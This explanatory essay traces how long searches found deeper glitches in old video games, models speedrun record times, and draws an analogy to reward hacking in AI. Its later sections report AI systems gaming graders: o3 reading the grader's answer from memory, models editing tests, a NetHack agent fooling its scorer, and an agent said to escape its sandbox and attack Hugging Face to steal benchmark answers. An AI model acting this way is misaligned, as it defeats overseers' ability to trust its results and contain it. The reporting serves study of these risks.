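The same contrast may help to explain why a similar mistake led to code execution in *Ocarina of Time* but only to misplaced objects in *Super Mario 64*. But Dullien's proof covers a tiny program and one flipped bit. Nobody has proved anything comparable about a whole game, and he thinks that with enough preparation, programs that resist exploitation are the exception. He points to several bugs that much of the security community considered harmless until somebody exploited them, including one in the Apache web server. TASVideos members made the same misjudgement about *Super Mario Bros.*

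*Super Mario 64* is less of an exception under Dullien's definition than on the depth scale. His definition covers any use of a weird machine that breaks a property the program should guarantee, and he regards control of the program counter as just the most convenient way to do that. If the property is that players need 70 stars to reach the last fight, they had thoroughly broken it by 2007.

### What favours depth and what blocks it

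The *Tony Hawk* games come close to a controlled test of memory protection, because the same bug runs through the series. On the Xbox, the overlong name gave icode4.coffee's author control of *Pro Skater 4*. The Xbox versions of *Underground* and *Underground 2* have stack cookies, which are random values placed next to return addresses. The game checks the cookie before using the address and stops if the value has changed. He couldn't find a way around this and gave up on those two games. According to him, the name still works in their PlayStation 2 and PC versions, which have no cookies. It also worked in the Xbox version of the later *American Wasteland*, because its developers had left the cookies out.

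The protection that Nintendo's older consoles lacked, which blocks code from running in data memory, is easier to get round. Later versions of the Xbox's software applied it to part of the console's memory. In *Pro Skater 3* the attacker's program landed in that part, so he linked together short pieces of the game's code to copy it somewhere it could run. Bos's *Corrupted Memories of Memory Corruption* traces this approach back to at least 1997, when a programmer known as Solar Designer published an attack that reused code already in memory. The old consoles' lack of protection made code execution easier, but it isn't the whole explanation.

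Patches do more to stop a long search for glitches, because they can remove the ones already found, as they did in the 2026 remake of *Ocarina of Time*. Dullien doubts that even randomly rearranging memory will stop someone who attacks the same program repeatedly, and speedrunners have attacked some programs for decades.

Having more people searching seems to shorten the time between the first sighting of a glitch and a usable exploit. *The Lost Levels*, with the whole *Super Mario Bros.* community behind it, took nineteen days, while *Prince of Persia* took twelve years. Part of that difference must come from the better tools available in 2025. More searchers don't guarantee deeper glitches, since *Super Mario 64* has had at least as much attention as any of the other games.

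Searchers also need a reason to look. The Barrier Skip bounty was larger if the trick worked in a live run, so people looked for something that would save time. In *Super Mario Bros.* the deepest exploit loses time, so a runner chasing the record had no reason to want it. OnehundredthCoin made his first cartridge-swap run for ACEVideos, a TASVideos event at which, in his words, "executing arbitrary code is, above all else, the primary objective". The later run without a second cartridge came from people who wanted to know whether it was possible.

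### Repairing the goal

When a discovery removes what players enjoyed about a category, they usually keep that category open to all methods and start a narrower one that either bans the new method or requires the content it skips. They rarely try to suppress the discovery.

A ban on a method covers only that method. A rule against Item Sliding, for example, wouldn't stop players from using too many arrows to make a barrier vanish. Dullien makes the same complaint about security measures that stop one way of exploiting a bug, comparing them to a blacklist. Bans also need a boundary. One TASVideos member considered making a *Pokémon Blue* run without arbitrary code execution, but saw that the route already used glitches that load partly chosen values from memory to produce unusual encounters. It was hard to say why arbitrary code execution should count as cheating and those glitches shouldn't.

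Players disagree about what counts as arbitrary code execution. In *At what point is executing arbitrary code actually arbitrary*, a discussion started by Nach, a member called Pokota argued that jumping to a game's ending does not qualify, because the ending is already in the program, but that adding a different game does. By that test, Masterjun's total-control run of *Super Mario World* would qualify, but the first credits glitch in that game would not. The depth scale puts both at step 5 because in both the processor ran bytes that a player had arranged.

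A rule that requires runners to play certain content avoids some of these disputes, but it protects only the content it names. The first completed run with Barrier Skip was gymnast86's in All Dungeons, a *Wind Waker HD* category that requires runners to play every dungeon. It beat the existing any% record by nearly 30 seconds, so for a time the restricted category had the faster run. The run included every dungeon but skipped the long hunt for pieces of the Triforce, along with the travelling and money-gathering it involves.

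These repairs work largely because the discoveries are public, since a community can hardly write a rule against a method it doesn't know about. Moderators see a video of each run, and runners gain credit by explaining a new trick.

### How fixed the rules were

Nobody changed the programs on the old cartridges, but the picture on the screen depends on more than the program. Dullien counts programmers' mistakes, hardware faults and damaged storage among the causes of weird states, and speedrunners have used all three.

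In March 2021 a runner called SHiFT showed how to speed up *SpongeBob SquarePants: Battle for Bikini Bottom* by smudging the Xbox disc in certain places. When the laser reaches a smudge, it loses focus and the game lags. The player pauses repeatedly during the lag to get through solid objects. *The dirty secret that makes speedrunning on 'SpongeBob' a lot faster* (Kasana, 2021) suggests making the smudges with saliva, sweat or carefully placed ketchup.

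Swapping cartridges makes use of memory that survives from one game to the next. In an old trick, the player starts *Super Mario Bros.*, puts in *Tennis* without switching off the console, takes a few steps on the court, and swaps back. *Tennis* stores its footstep count in the same memory cell where *Super Mario Bros.* stores the number of the starting world, so the steps select the world. For his own swap, OnehundredthCoin instead used *Super Mario Bros. 3*, which seemed to offer the fastest code execution, and set the starting world from there as well. *NES Super Mario Bros. 3 "game end glitch" in 00:00.32* (OnehundredthCoin, 2021) had already reached that game's ending in about a third of a second, using thousands of emulated button presses per second.

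The 2026 *Super Mario Bros.* run depends on how the processor and graphics chip clocks happen to line up when the console powers on, so the same disk and button presses can lead to different results.

Players were therefore searching beyond the program itself, using a disc's surface, a second cartridge or the state of a clock. Widening the search this way can produce a new kind of exploit without closer study of the original code. Only people's rules limit what players may use. Speed Demos Archive bans crooked cartridges, and most communities don't allow cartridge swaps. SHiFT also advised against smudging discs, because it can ruin them.

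## What record times and glitch catalogues show about jumps

Most of the games compared so far are ones that players broke unusually deeply, so they can't show how often a long search leads to a sudden jump. Lists of record times cover many more games, including plenty that nobody has broken dramatically.

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected every category with at least 50 world records among the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com. In October 2022 there were 25 such categories, with 1,731 records in total. They repeated the analysis with the 1,000 most popular games, which had 53 such categories, and got much the same results.

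### How the gains shrink

Their model relates the size of each gain to the number of records so far:

log log(R_t / R_{t+1}) = α + β log t + ε

R_t is the time of the t-th record in a category, and R_{t+1} is the time of the next one. The inner logarithm measures the gain as a proportion. If a record falls from 1,000 seconds to 990, the logarithm of the ratio is about 0.01, or 1 per cent. The outer logarithm turns a steady pattern of shrinking gains into a straight line. α sets the size of the first gain, and β sets how fast gains shrink as records accumulate. The error term, ε, accounts for individual gains being larger or smaller than the trend, and is assumed to follow a bell curve. Each category has its own α and β, but the model treats these as varying around shared averages, so the estimates for a category with few records also draw on data from the others.

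Without the outer logarithm, the typical gain is e^α × t^β. For the first 50 records in each category, the average α was −2.484 and the average β was −0.934. These averages give a typical first gain of about 8 per cent (e^−2.484 ≈ 0.083) and a typical gain after the tenth record of about 1 per cent (0.083 × 10^−0.934 ≈ 0.0097). The last column of the table uses the spread of ε in the same fit.

| Records so far (t) | Typical gain | On a 20-minute run | Range for 95 per cent of gains |
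|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97% | 11.6 seconds | 0.12% to 7.6% |
| 20 | 0.51% | 6.1 seconds | 0.06% to 4.0% |
| 50 | 0.22% | 2.6 seconds | 0.03% to 1.7% |

The value of β also determines whether the record time has a floor above zero. With β at −1, the gains shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their total grows without limit, though very slowly. With β at −2, they shrink like 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the total never passes 1.65. The total has a limit for any β below −1, so the record time has a floor. At −1 or above, the total has no limit, and the time would eventually approach zero.

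The estimate of −0.934 is just above that boundary, but its 95 per cent interval runs from −1.011 to −0.858, so Erdil and Sevilla could not say whether the typical speedrun has a floor. Real games do have one, since even a perfect run takes some time. The first ten records alone gave a β of −1.297, which would put the floor at roughly 60 per cent of the first record. Even with a β of −0.934, halving a record would take about 500 improvements if every gain were typical. The any% record of *Ocarina of Time* has fallen to about 1 per cent of its 2003 value, so some of its gains must have been much larger than typical.

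The model was tested by using the first ten records in each category to predict the size of every later gain, 1,481 in all. Its average error was 0.591 per cent, compared with 0.768 per cent for always predicting no gain. On a measure that squares the errors, the model's advantage was much smaller, 3.203 against 3.332 per cent. Squaring gives the biggest errors the most weight, and these came from a few very large gains that every model had trouble predicting.

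### Gains far off the trend

Some large gains need no special explanation, because gains vary so much in size around the trend. Erdil and Sevilla report that the model is wrong by a factor of about seven in roughly 2 per cent of cases, as expected from the bell curve.

They treat trend breaks, where a slowly improving series switches to faster progress, as a separate matter. Only a few of their series had one, and none appeared to have two. This was too little data to test any model of them, so they left the problem to others. Sevilla's earlier *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning* (2021), which covered 22 categories, described some of them as having "successive cascades of improvements". In both studies the authors identified breaks by eye, so the count depends partly on what they took to be a break.

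A real drop in record time can be far from the trend. In *Ocarina of Time*, the Ganondoor wrong warp cut the record from 46:52 to 34:59 in April 2012, according to Ray. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the old time to the new is 0.29. It is uncertain where this record falls in the series, so the table includes two possible positions.

| Assumed record number | Predicted log ratio | Actual divided by predicted | Odds in an average category | Odds if categories differ as much as the fit allows |
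|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0051 | 58 | 1 in 13,500 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 50 | 0.0022 | 135 | 1 in 470,000 | 1 in 29,000 |

These odds make the drop seem more surprising than it was, because it is famous for being large. Among 1,700 records, one event with odds of 1 in 2,400 would be unremarkable. But the model treats each error as independent of the last, and here the large gains came close together. Runners had gone from 34:59 to under 25 minutes by the middle of the same month. A 25 per cent drop would also be fairly ordinary for the first or second record in a new category, so Ganondoor is probably better treated as the start of a new series than as an outlier in the old one.

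The same thing happened again in January 2020, when Lozoots cut the record from 16:58 to 13:48 (a log ratio of 0.21) and then to 12:59, according to Kotaku Australia. *Ocarina of Time* now has at least two breaks in one category, while Erdil and Sevilla saw no more than one in any category they studied. They consider the site's records reliable only from about 2010, so data limited to that period would also miss most of this game's earlier large drops.

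Records by live players also mix discovery with skill. A reader of Sevilla's 2021 study suggested using tool-assisted runs instead, where people can use a new trick before anyone has mastered it, and Sevilla agreed. In the tool-assisted *Super Mario World* credits runs, Masterjun's two new methods cut the time by 36 per cent and then by 58 per cent, and the next five years of refinement saved 0.7 per cent. These abrupt falls and long plateaus are much clearer than those in most live records, though they come from one unusual game.

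### The same model on machine-learning benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla studied speedruns partly to forecast progress in AI, where benchmarks (standard tests of AI programs) rarely have many successive records. They collected 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. The longest series had 13.

Benchmark scores are error rates between 0 and 1, so gains were measured in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the error rate to the success rate. A fall from 20 per cent errors to 10 per cent is a gain of 0.81. The average β was −0.573, so the tenth improvement was typically about 27 per cent as large as the first, compared with 12 per cent in speedruns. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the scales differ.

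They then predicted the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks. The model's average error was 10.6 per cent, compared with 16.9 per cent when predicting no improvement. A version in which gains shrink exponentially did almost as well, and the series were too short to determine which was right. They concluded that the benchmarks were still far from their floors, and that an improvement ten times larger than recent ones should happen about once in every fifty improvements. The first conclusion applies to the benchmarks of 2021, many of which are now obsolete.

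More recent data come from a contest that borrows the name "speedrun", in which people train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) covers its 92 records from May 2024 to August 2026, during which the time fell from 45 minutes to 40 seconds. Six gains were larger than 20 per cent, and five of those were among the first twelve records. Contestants also reused each other's ideas heavily, which the contest's rules strongly encourage. One technique, called value embeddings, first appeared in record 14 and came back in seven later ones.

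### Why blind search cannot explain the records

If runners learned nothing from one attempt to the next, and each attempt were a random draw from the same range of times, a record with a 10 per cent chance of being beaten on each attempt would last about ten attempts. The new record would on average have a 5 per cent chance of being beaten, so it would last about twenty.

Erdil and Sevilla prove that the number of attempts needed grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, with each record. The factor is larger than 2 because a lucky attempt sometimes lands far beyond the halfway point and then takes many attempts to beat. If runners made attempts at a constant rate, the waits between records would grow by the same factor, so a one-month wait would become more than twelve years five records later. In the real data, waits stay about the same or lengthen slowly, and Erdil and Sevilla consider the difference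 too obvious to need a statistical test.

Blind sampling can't explain the number of records, even with a growing number of runners. Under blind sampling, the n-th attempt has a 1/n chance of setting a record, as Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017) explain in *On the Records*. A billion attempts would therefore produce about 21 records on average, and fifty records would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts. Every category in Erdil and Sevilla's data has at least fifty records, yet speedrun.com holds only about 5.4 million runs across all games, according to Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025) in *We Call This Controller Skip*. Runners don't submit most of their failed attempts, but including those would still leave the total far too low.

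Blind sampling, which treats attempts as independent draws from a fixed range, also fails to explain records outside speedrunning. Berdahl and colleagues compared 171 series of records in sports, games, technology and biology, including the 100 metres, Minesweeper and the largest pumpkin, and the model matched almost none of them.

The economist Charles Jones has proposed a version of random sampling that avoids the problem. If people can combine every new idea with all the earlier ones, N ideas give 2^N combinations to try. If attempts grow that fast, the waits between records stay constant. Erdil and Sevilla object that this explains too little, because a theory that allows any pattern of growth in attempts can fit any series of records. Their objection is fair, but glitches do combine in this way, as the edible Chuck and the tongue swap did in *Super Mario World*. We can't tell from the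 records how many of the possible combinations anyone tried.

Runners' attempts improved over time, as one would expect if search builds on earlier finds. But practice also improves attempts, so data from a community that only polished a single route would rule out blind sampling just as firmly. Showing that shared discoveries matter requires other evidence.

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) analyzes 6.8 million attempts in nine fields, including superconductors, programming contests and Formula 1, but not speedrunning. Its data include failed attempts, which most speedrun data leave out. Records accumulated faster than blind sampling would allow, but more slowly than if each attempt had the same chance of success. They also came in bursts, and the longer a field had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take.

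Their model reproduces this pattern with two kinds of attempt. Usually, people try to improve one part of the best existing solution. Occasionally, somebody starts over with every part new. When a change to one part succeeds, the search moves on to the next part, where there may be more to gain, and this produces the bursts.

Under the model, hiding the best solution should slow everyone else down. Yin and Wang tested this on a series of programming contests that were fully open at first, but whose organisers later kept solutions secret for the first two days. Over matched periods, the open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records. Speedrunning is closest to the open contests, since speedrunners normally publish their videos and methods. But the model doesn't treat new kinds of solution separately. A fresh start in the model assigns new scores to the same list of parts, whereas code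 execution adds something new to the list for *Super Mario Bros.*

### The causes of 237 Mario glitches

Forward and colleagues studied glitches instead of record times. They took 237 glitches from the Super Mario Wiki and sorted them by the programming mistake behind each one, with two systems that software engineers use for ordinary bugs. The broader system, the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, has eight categories despite its name, and they found examples of six.

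| Kind of error | *Super Mario Bros.* | *Super Mario Bros. 3* | *Super Mario World* | *Super Mario 64* | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and state | 9 (28%) | 22 (41%) | 14 (39%) | 62 (54%) | 107 (45%) |
| Handling of unusual situations | 4 (12%) | 11 (20%) | 6 (17%) | 25 (22%) | 46 (19%) |
| Input and memory | 16 (50%) | 15 (28%) | 5 (14%) | 6 (5%) | 42 (18%) |
| Code quality | 2 (6%) | 5 (9%) | 9 (25%) | 5 (4%) | 21 (9%) |
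| Boundaries of objects and levels | 1 (3%) | 1 (2%) | 2 (6%) | 16 (14%) | 20 (8%) |
| Misuse of a function | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (0%) |
| Total | 32 | 54 | 36 | 115 | 237 |

In an error of time and state, the game does things in the wrong order or acts on old information. For example, if a hammer kills Mario while he is climbing a vine in level 5-2 of *Super Mario Bros.*, he may restart the level still climbing, with no vine. Errors of input and memory include values that the game fails to check and numbers that grow too large. In the same game, a player with 128 lives who loses one gets a game over. The study's text puts this group at a third of all the glitches, but its counts make it 18 per cent.

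The share of input and memory errors fell from 50 per cent in the 1985 game to 5 per cent in *Super Mario 64*. Forward and colleagues suggest that Nintendo's programmers had gained experience and better tools. The games also became far more complicated, from about 8,000 lines of assembly code in the 1985 game to over 600,000 lines, mostly in C, in a reconstruction of *Super Mario 64*. Much of the fall in the percentage comes from this growth. The number of input and memory errors fell by ten, while errors of time and state rose by 53.

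Ten of the glitches involve reading or writing past the end of a list or other block of memory, the kind of mistake behind several of the code-execution exploits. None of the ten is in *Super Mario 64*, which fits with players' failure to run code there. But only one is in *Super Mario World*, where players ran code earlier than in any of the other games compared here. One suitable mistake is enough to run code, so the percentages are a poor guide to depth. Errors of time and state can also lead to deep exploits. Stale reference manipulation in *Ocarina of Time*, which works because the game keeps an out-of-date address, is presumably one of these errors.

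Sorting the glitches involves a good deal of judgement, because Forward and colleagues inferred each cause from what happens on screen, without checking the games' code. They reproduced all except three of the glitches in the three older games, but could not perform the ones in *Super Mario 64*, which they put down to "a lack of skill".

The catalogue can't show whether search leads to new kinds of exploit, mainly because it doesn't date the discoveries. It lists games in order of release, so the fall from 50 to 5 per cent shows how Nintendo's programming changed between 1985 and 1996, not whether players found different kinds of glitch in 2020 than in 1990. That would require a dated list of glitches for each game, with the depth of each find, and nobody seems to have published one for more than a handful of games. A study by researchers of cultural evolution might help. Its project page,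 *Innovation in video game speedruns*, describes the research as mostly done and gives 2023 as the hoped-for date of a preprint, but none seems to have appeared.

### What the lists leave out

When communities create new categories after a powerful exploit, anyone who studies one category at a time can miss the jump. In *Ocarina of Time*, stale reference manipulation (SRM) transformed any%, but the record for "Defeat Ganon, No SRM" continued to fall gradually afterward.

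That category had its own jump in early 2024, when Ganonfloor brought the record down by 16 per cent. But runners were submitting record-breaking times almost daily, according to Scott, so the fall was spread over many records. A model that uses only the gain from one record to the next would show a series of moderate improvements. The record times also give a misleading date for the discovery, because Glitches0and0stuff had found the underlying trick, duplicating rooms, in 2009.

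Leaderboards can also lose jumps because many keep only each player's best time. On ZeldaSpeedRuns' any% board for *Ocarina of Time*, six players have times below eight minutes, and the seventh has 17:01. The gap shows that something drastic happened, but the board doesn't record the steps. Lozoots, who set the two records of January 2020, appears there only with a 19:04 from 2018. The board dates the current best time, CountLG's 3:47, to October 2024.

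The choice of games also matters, because Erdil and Sevilla's minimum of 50 records favours categories that runners have refined for a long time. If, after a category's twentieth record, somebody found a way to finish the game in seconds, there might be so little left to improve that the category would never qualify. Their larger sample of 53 categories has the same minimum, so it can't correct for this. Popular games, which attract more people looking for glitches, are also overrepresented. Forward and colleagues studied four games from one series by one company, and relied on a wiki that lists only what fans thought worth writing down.

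A record's date is a poor measure of the effort that went into it. In the discussion of *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning*, Sevilla found that a record's position in the series predicted its time much better than its date did. He took this to mean that the number of attempts was what mattered, but there is no good count of attempts. A burst of records may also come from a single player. Berdahl and colleagues found that four athletes set 48 of the 55 world records in the women's pole vault, and one person can dominate a speedrun in the same way, as Suigi does in *Super Mario 64*.

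Their study of marathons shows how much a list of records leaves out. The course record in New York fell by 15 per cent in the first five years, up to 1975, and by only another 5 per cent in the next forty. But the times of the top 100 finishers first grew closer together and then, from the early 1980s, spread out again. Glitch hunting may also have periods when players learn a lot about a game without any effect on the record.

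The most serious limit is still that time saved doesn't measure depth. The table compares five changes described earlier and gives their steps on the depth scale.

| Change | Times | Fall | Step | Deeper than earlier exploits in that game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Super Mario World*, edible Chuck (tool-assisted, 2014) | 1:39.74 to 41.98 seconds | 58% | 5 | No |
| *Ocarina of Time*, Ganondoor (2012) | 46:52 to 34:59 | 25% | 3 | No |
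| *Ocarina of Time*, credits warp (2020) | 16:58 to 13:48 | 19% | 4 or 5 | Yes, by runners' own definition |
| *The Lost Levels*, code execution (tool-assisted) | 8:03.9 to 7:44.7 | 4% | 5 | Yes |
| *Super Mario Bros.*, code execution (tool-assisted, 2026) | Slower than 4:57.31 | None | 5 | Yes, without a second cartridge |

The two largest drops in record time came from exploits no deeper than earlier ones in the same game, but five hand-picked cases can't establish a general relationship between a glitch's depth and the time it saves.

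Cook and colleagues raise a related difficulty when they consider how a program might search for glitches. They note that players often find a glitch by accident, long before anybody sees a use for it, so its discovery does not appear in the record. In a small test, their program pressed random buttons in a training version of the platform game *Celeste Classic*. It soon rediscovered the known trick of jumping up through spikes that kill only a player who is moving towards them. They stress that rediscovering a known trick differs from searching for new glitches. In their view, a contest built on known glitches may not show whether a program can find an entirely new class of glitch.

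## What the record implies for AI systems that optimize a proxy

AI developers also rely on proxies, because they can seldom measure exactly what they want. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually does more of whatever raised that number. Developers base the reward on something close to their goal, such as points in a game, tests that a piece of code passes, or a human judge's approval. When a program earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend, they call it reward hacking or specification gaming.

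The history of speedrunning suggests an argument about such systems:

1. In several old games, long search against fixed rules led to deeper kinds of exploit than players had known before.
2. Weaker search had given little sign of them.
3. AI training also searches for high scores under a fixed scoring rule, and so does an AI agent working on a task.
4. Therefore, the harm that a flawed scoring rule does under weak search may be a poor guide to the harm it does under strong search.

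The games offer mixed evidence that longer search finds deeper glitches. Long search has not led to code execution in *Super Mario 64*, and better tools may explain much of the depth that players reached in other games. That uncertainty matters less for AI, because developers tend to increase both the amount and the quality of search with each new model.

Deep exploits were hard to predict from record times. But even a weak search can find a symptom of a deep flaw, such as MissingNo., long before anyone understands what the flaw makes possible.

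### Who has made the comparison

The few written comparisons of speedrunning with AI are mostly blog posts. In a short post on the forum LessWrong, Jay Bailey recommends convoluted glitches as a way to build intuition about strong optimisation. He thinks sceptics underestimate the difference between a program that works in normal use and one that still works when somebody deliberately pushes it into rare states. A commenter objected that players use outside knowledge of how the game is built, which an AI inside its own world would lack. Another replied that evolutionary and reinforcement-learning programs are famous for finding exploits from within a game, with no model of how it works.

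*Speedrun ruiner research idea*, another forum post, proposes a tool that would spot and block glitches in any game by watching its memory. The post argues that if the tool worked on speedrunners, it would probably also protect the environments in which developers train AI. The post puts the chance of building a general tool at 25 per cent, and the chance that its methods would carry over to modern AI training at 50 per cent.

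*On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, groups speedrunners with hackers, burglars and stage magicians. A speedrunner sees numbers in memory where ordinary players see walls and levels. Karnofsky's *Tool-assisted speedrunning* treats the hobby as a metaphor for science, not for AI.

Erdil and Sevilla studied speedrun records with AI in mind, but their question was about performance, namely whether AI capabilities would improve smoothly or in jumps. None of these writers asks whether anyone could have foreseen a game's deepest exploit from its records.

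### What a fitted curve misses

Two past records are enough for a rough test. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the gap between the live record and the best tool-assisted time under live rules shrank from 366 frames in April 2007 to 41 in April 2021, or about 14 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have been 17 frames in October 2026. Forecasts for *Ocarina of Time*, which has no comparable target, assume that the full run time shrinks by a constant percentage each year.

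| Game | Records used | Forecast for | Forecast | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Super Mario Bros.* | April 2007, April 2021 | October 2026 | 4:54.55 | 4:54.299 |
| *Ocarina of Time* | 2003, early 2012 | Mid-April 2012 | About 52 minutes | Under 25 minutes |
| *Ocarina of Time* | 2003, early 2012 | Mid-2014 | About 31 minutes | 18:10 |
| *Ocarina of Time* | Late 2008, early 2012 | Mid-2014 | About 40 minutes | 18:10 |
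| *Ocarina of Time* | Mid-2014, mid-2019 | February 2020 | About 16:50 | 9:56 |

The *Super Mario Bros.* forecast is off by a quarter of a second, but it had little room for error. In April 2021 the record was only 0.68 seconds from the target, so any forecast between the two would have looked accurate. The forecast is also irrelevant to code execution, which players achieved in the same period with a run too slow to affect the record.

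In *Ocarina of Time*, the forecasts made just before the wrong warps of 2012 miss the drop. For mid-2014, the forecast that starts from 2003 does better than the one that starts from 2008 because it covers more of the earlier jumps. A forecaster who has seen several jumps can include their average effect without knowing when the next will come. The forecast based on the steady years from 2014 to 2019, which contained no such jump, fails badly.

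These dates were chosen with the drops already known, which makes curves look less accurate than they are. A forecast made in 2015 for 2018 would have done well. Curves predict well for most of a game's history but miss the few largest drops.

### Reward hacking in experiments

AI researchers can measure directly what happens when a program searches harder for a high score. Their older experiments used systems far weaker than today's, and their results differ on whether the harm grows smoothly as the search intensifies.

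*Back to Basics*, a 2018 paper by Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, describes an unexpected bug in the Atari game *Q\*bert*, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. The researchers had trained networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy, which makes many random changes to a network and favours the changes that score well. One agent finished the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The cubes blinked and the agent collected almost a million points, without the game moving on to the second level. The researchers could not explain why, and the same network managed it in only 8 of 30 test runs. The agent had no readable copy of the game's code, so an agent can find at least some glitches without knowledge from outside the game.

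Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied a case in which harm was predictable. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" model in place of the human judge and trained smaller models, the proxies, to imitate its ratings. They then had a language model write many answers, picked the one that a proxy rated highest, and scored it with the gold model. The gold score followed a simple formula:

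R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the picked answers differ from the language model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α and β depend on the proxy. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would rise to 1.25 at d = 2.5 and fall back to 0 at d = 5, while the proxy's score kept rising. A researcher who had measured only as far as d = 2 would already see the gold score rising more slowly and could forecast the decline.

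*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports abrupt changes in behaviour as networks get larger. In one simulation, a network controls a car that is joining a busy motorway. The designers want short journeys for everyone, but they reward high average speed. Small networks merge the car into traffic. Larger ones stop it permanently on the slip road, because merging slows down the many cars already on the motorway. This raises the average speed, but the stopped car never arrives. Every network could have stopped the car, but only the larger ones learned to increase the reward this way. Harm can therefore jump without a network gaining new ways to act on its environment, and tests on small networks alone would have suggested that the reward was safe.

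*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in *NetHack*, a dungeon game from 1987. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues asked an agent to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. They added a reward based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. The agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time, far more than they had expected, but it had hardly left the first level. The scoring code checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the player. The agent hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make every monster on screen keep changing its appearance. Sooner or later, a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle.

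Earlier programs had trained in the same environment without finding this flaw. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that their agent explored more thoroughly and so reached rarer parts of the game. That is only a guess, but it closely fits the argument from speedrunning, since the flaw had been there all along and the scoring rule had looked sound because weaker searchers missed it.

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 such cases because they were surprising, just as journalists write about dramatic glitches, so their collection cannot show how often stronger search leads to worse exploits. Measuring that requires tests that count every run.

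In 2025 Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, of the evaluation group METR, reported such counts in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. They gave OpenAI's model o3 two sets of programming and research tasks, and it cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set and 30.4 per cent on the other. They thought the difference arose partly because the model could see the entire scoring program in the second set. In one task, o3 had to write fast code. Instead, it searched the running program's memory for the answer the grader had already worked out, and returned that. Speedrunners made similar progress once they had readable copies of their games.

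*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time in one version of the benchmark. Some models edited the tests, and others redefined what "equal" meant so that any answer would match. More capable models generally cheated more. The rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work, because the task leaves no honest way to pass.

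By 2026 the problem had reached real computer systems. According to PentesterLab (2026), an OpenAI agent broke out of its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal a benchmark's answers instead of solving its tasks.

### Software flaws in days

Players took 21 years to run their own code in *Super Mario World* and 40 in *Super Mario Bros.* AI has shortened comparable searches in modern software to days.

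Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, describes how the security company XBOW broke through the defences of Google's Chrome browser between 2 and 7 August 2026. The exploit let a web page start a program on the visitor's computer. It combined three flaws, each of which gave the attacker the access needed to use the next, much as glitches combine in old games. Dolan-Gavitt says a team of four would have needed six to nine months to do this before language models. XBOW's first such exploit took two months, and its second took six days and cost about $40,000 in AI model fees. Google paid a reward of $250,000.

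AI agents searched the code, tested ideas and built the stages of the exploit, but XBOW's researchers chose the targets, challenged the results, redirected searches and decided which parts to join. Nobody asked any one agent to produce the whole exploit.

If months of a team's work fit into a week, developers of a system that optimizes a proxy have much less time between the first odd result and the exploit it leads to.

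### AI agents as speedrunners

AI agents have not yet done much in speedrunning itself. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) tested more than ten models on nine games, usually on a single level or the first part of the game. In the main version, an agent has 200 turns to edit a complete list of button presses, have it played back, and learn whether the run reached the goal and in how many frames. No agent matched a human world record.

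Part of the study directly compares weak and strong search in *SuperTux*, a free game similar to *Super Mario Bros.* The agents started with either nothing or a slow run of 9,498 frames. Of those given the slow run, some could test one list per turn and others up to 200.

| Model | Frames, starting with nothing | Frames, slow run and one test per turn | Frames, slow run and up to 200 tests per turn |
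|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |

With one test per turn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved the slow run by less than 1 per cent. With 200, it improved the run by 81 per cent and came within 7 per cent of the human record. The large gain could not have been predicted from the small one alone. However, the agents that started with nothing had already shown that a far better route was possible, so the extra tests helped the model escape a bad starting point rather than uncover a new kind of exploit.

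OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cut three frames from an 18,834-frame tool-assisted run of *Super Mario Bros.* from 2003. Human authors have since beaten the 2003 run by about 18 seconds. When an agent combined two good runs, the result was 26 frames faster than the better one.

Fujinuma and colleagues describe no glitch that was new to human players, and no AI discovery seems to have entered a record speedrun. This is weak evidence about what AI can find, because two hundred turns are very few compared with decades of play, newer models have already surpassed the ones in the study, and players do not always record what help they had. As early as 2018, a simple program also found an unfamiliar glitch in an old game, *Q\*bert*, though nobody had set it to look for one.

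### Objections and replies

Old consoles were unusually easy to break, so the deepest exploits may reflect the hardware of the time more than they reflect search. Protections do make a difference, as stack cookies did in two of the *Tony Hawk* games, but XBOW broke a browser with several layers of defence. In *jailbreaking the switch 2*, Hajhamid (2026) describes taking control of Nintendo's current console after about two weeks of hard work with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. He first had the agent try to break in by itself through the console's built-in browser, and it failed. He then looked for a less protected way in and found one through a game written for the previous console.

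One weak component can therefore undo much of the protection around it. Many scoring rules used in AI have little protection. For example, the grader that o3 exploited kept the correct answer in the same running program as the code it was grading.

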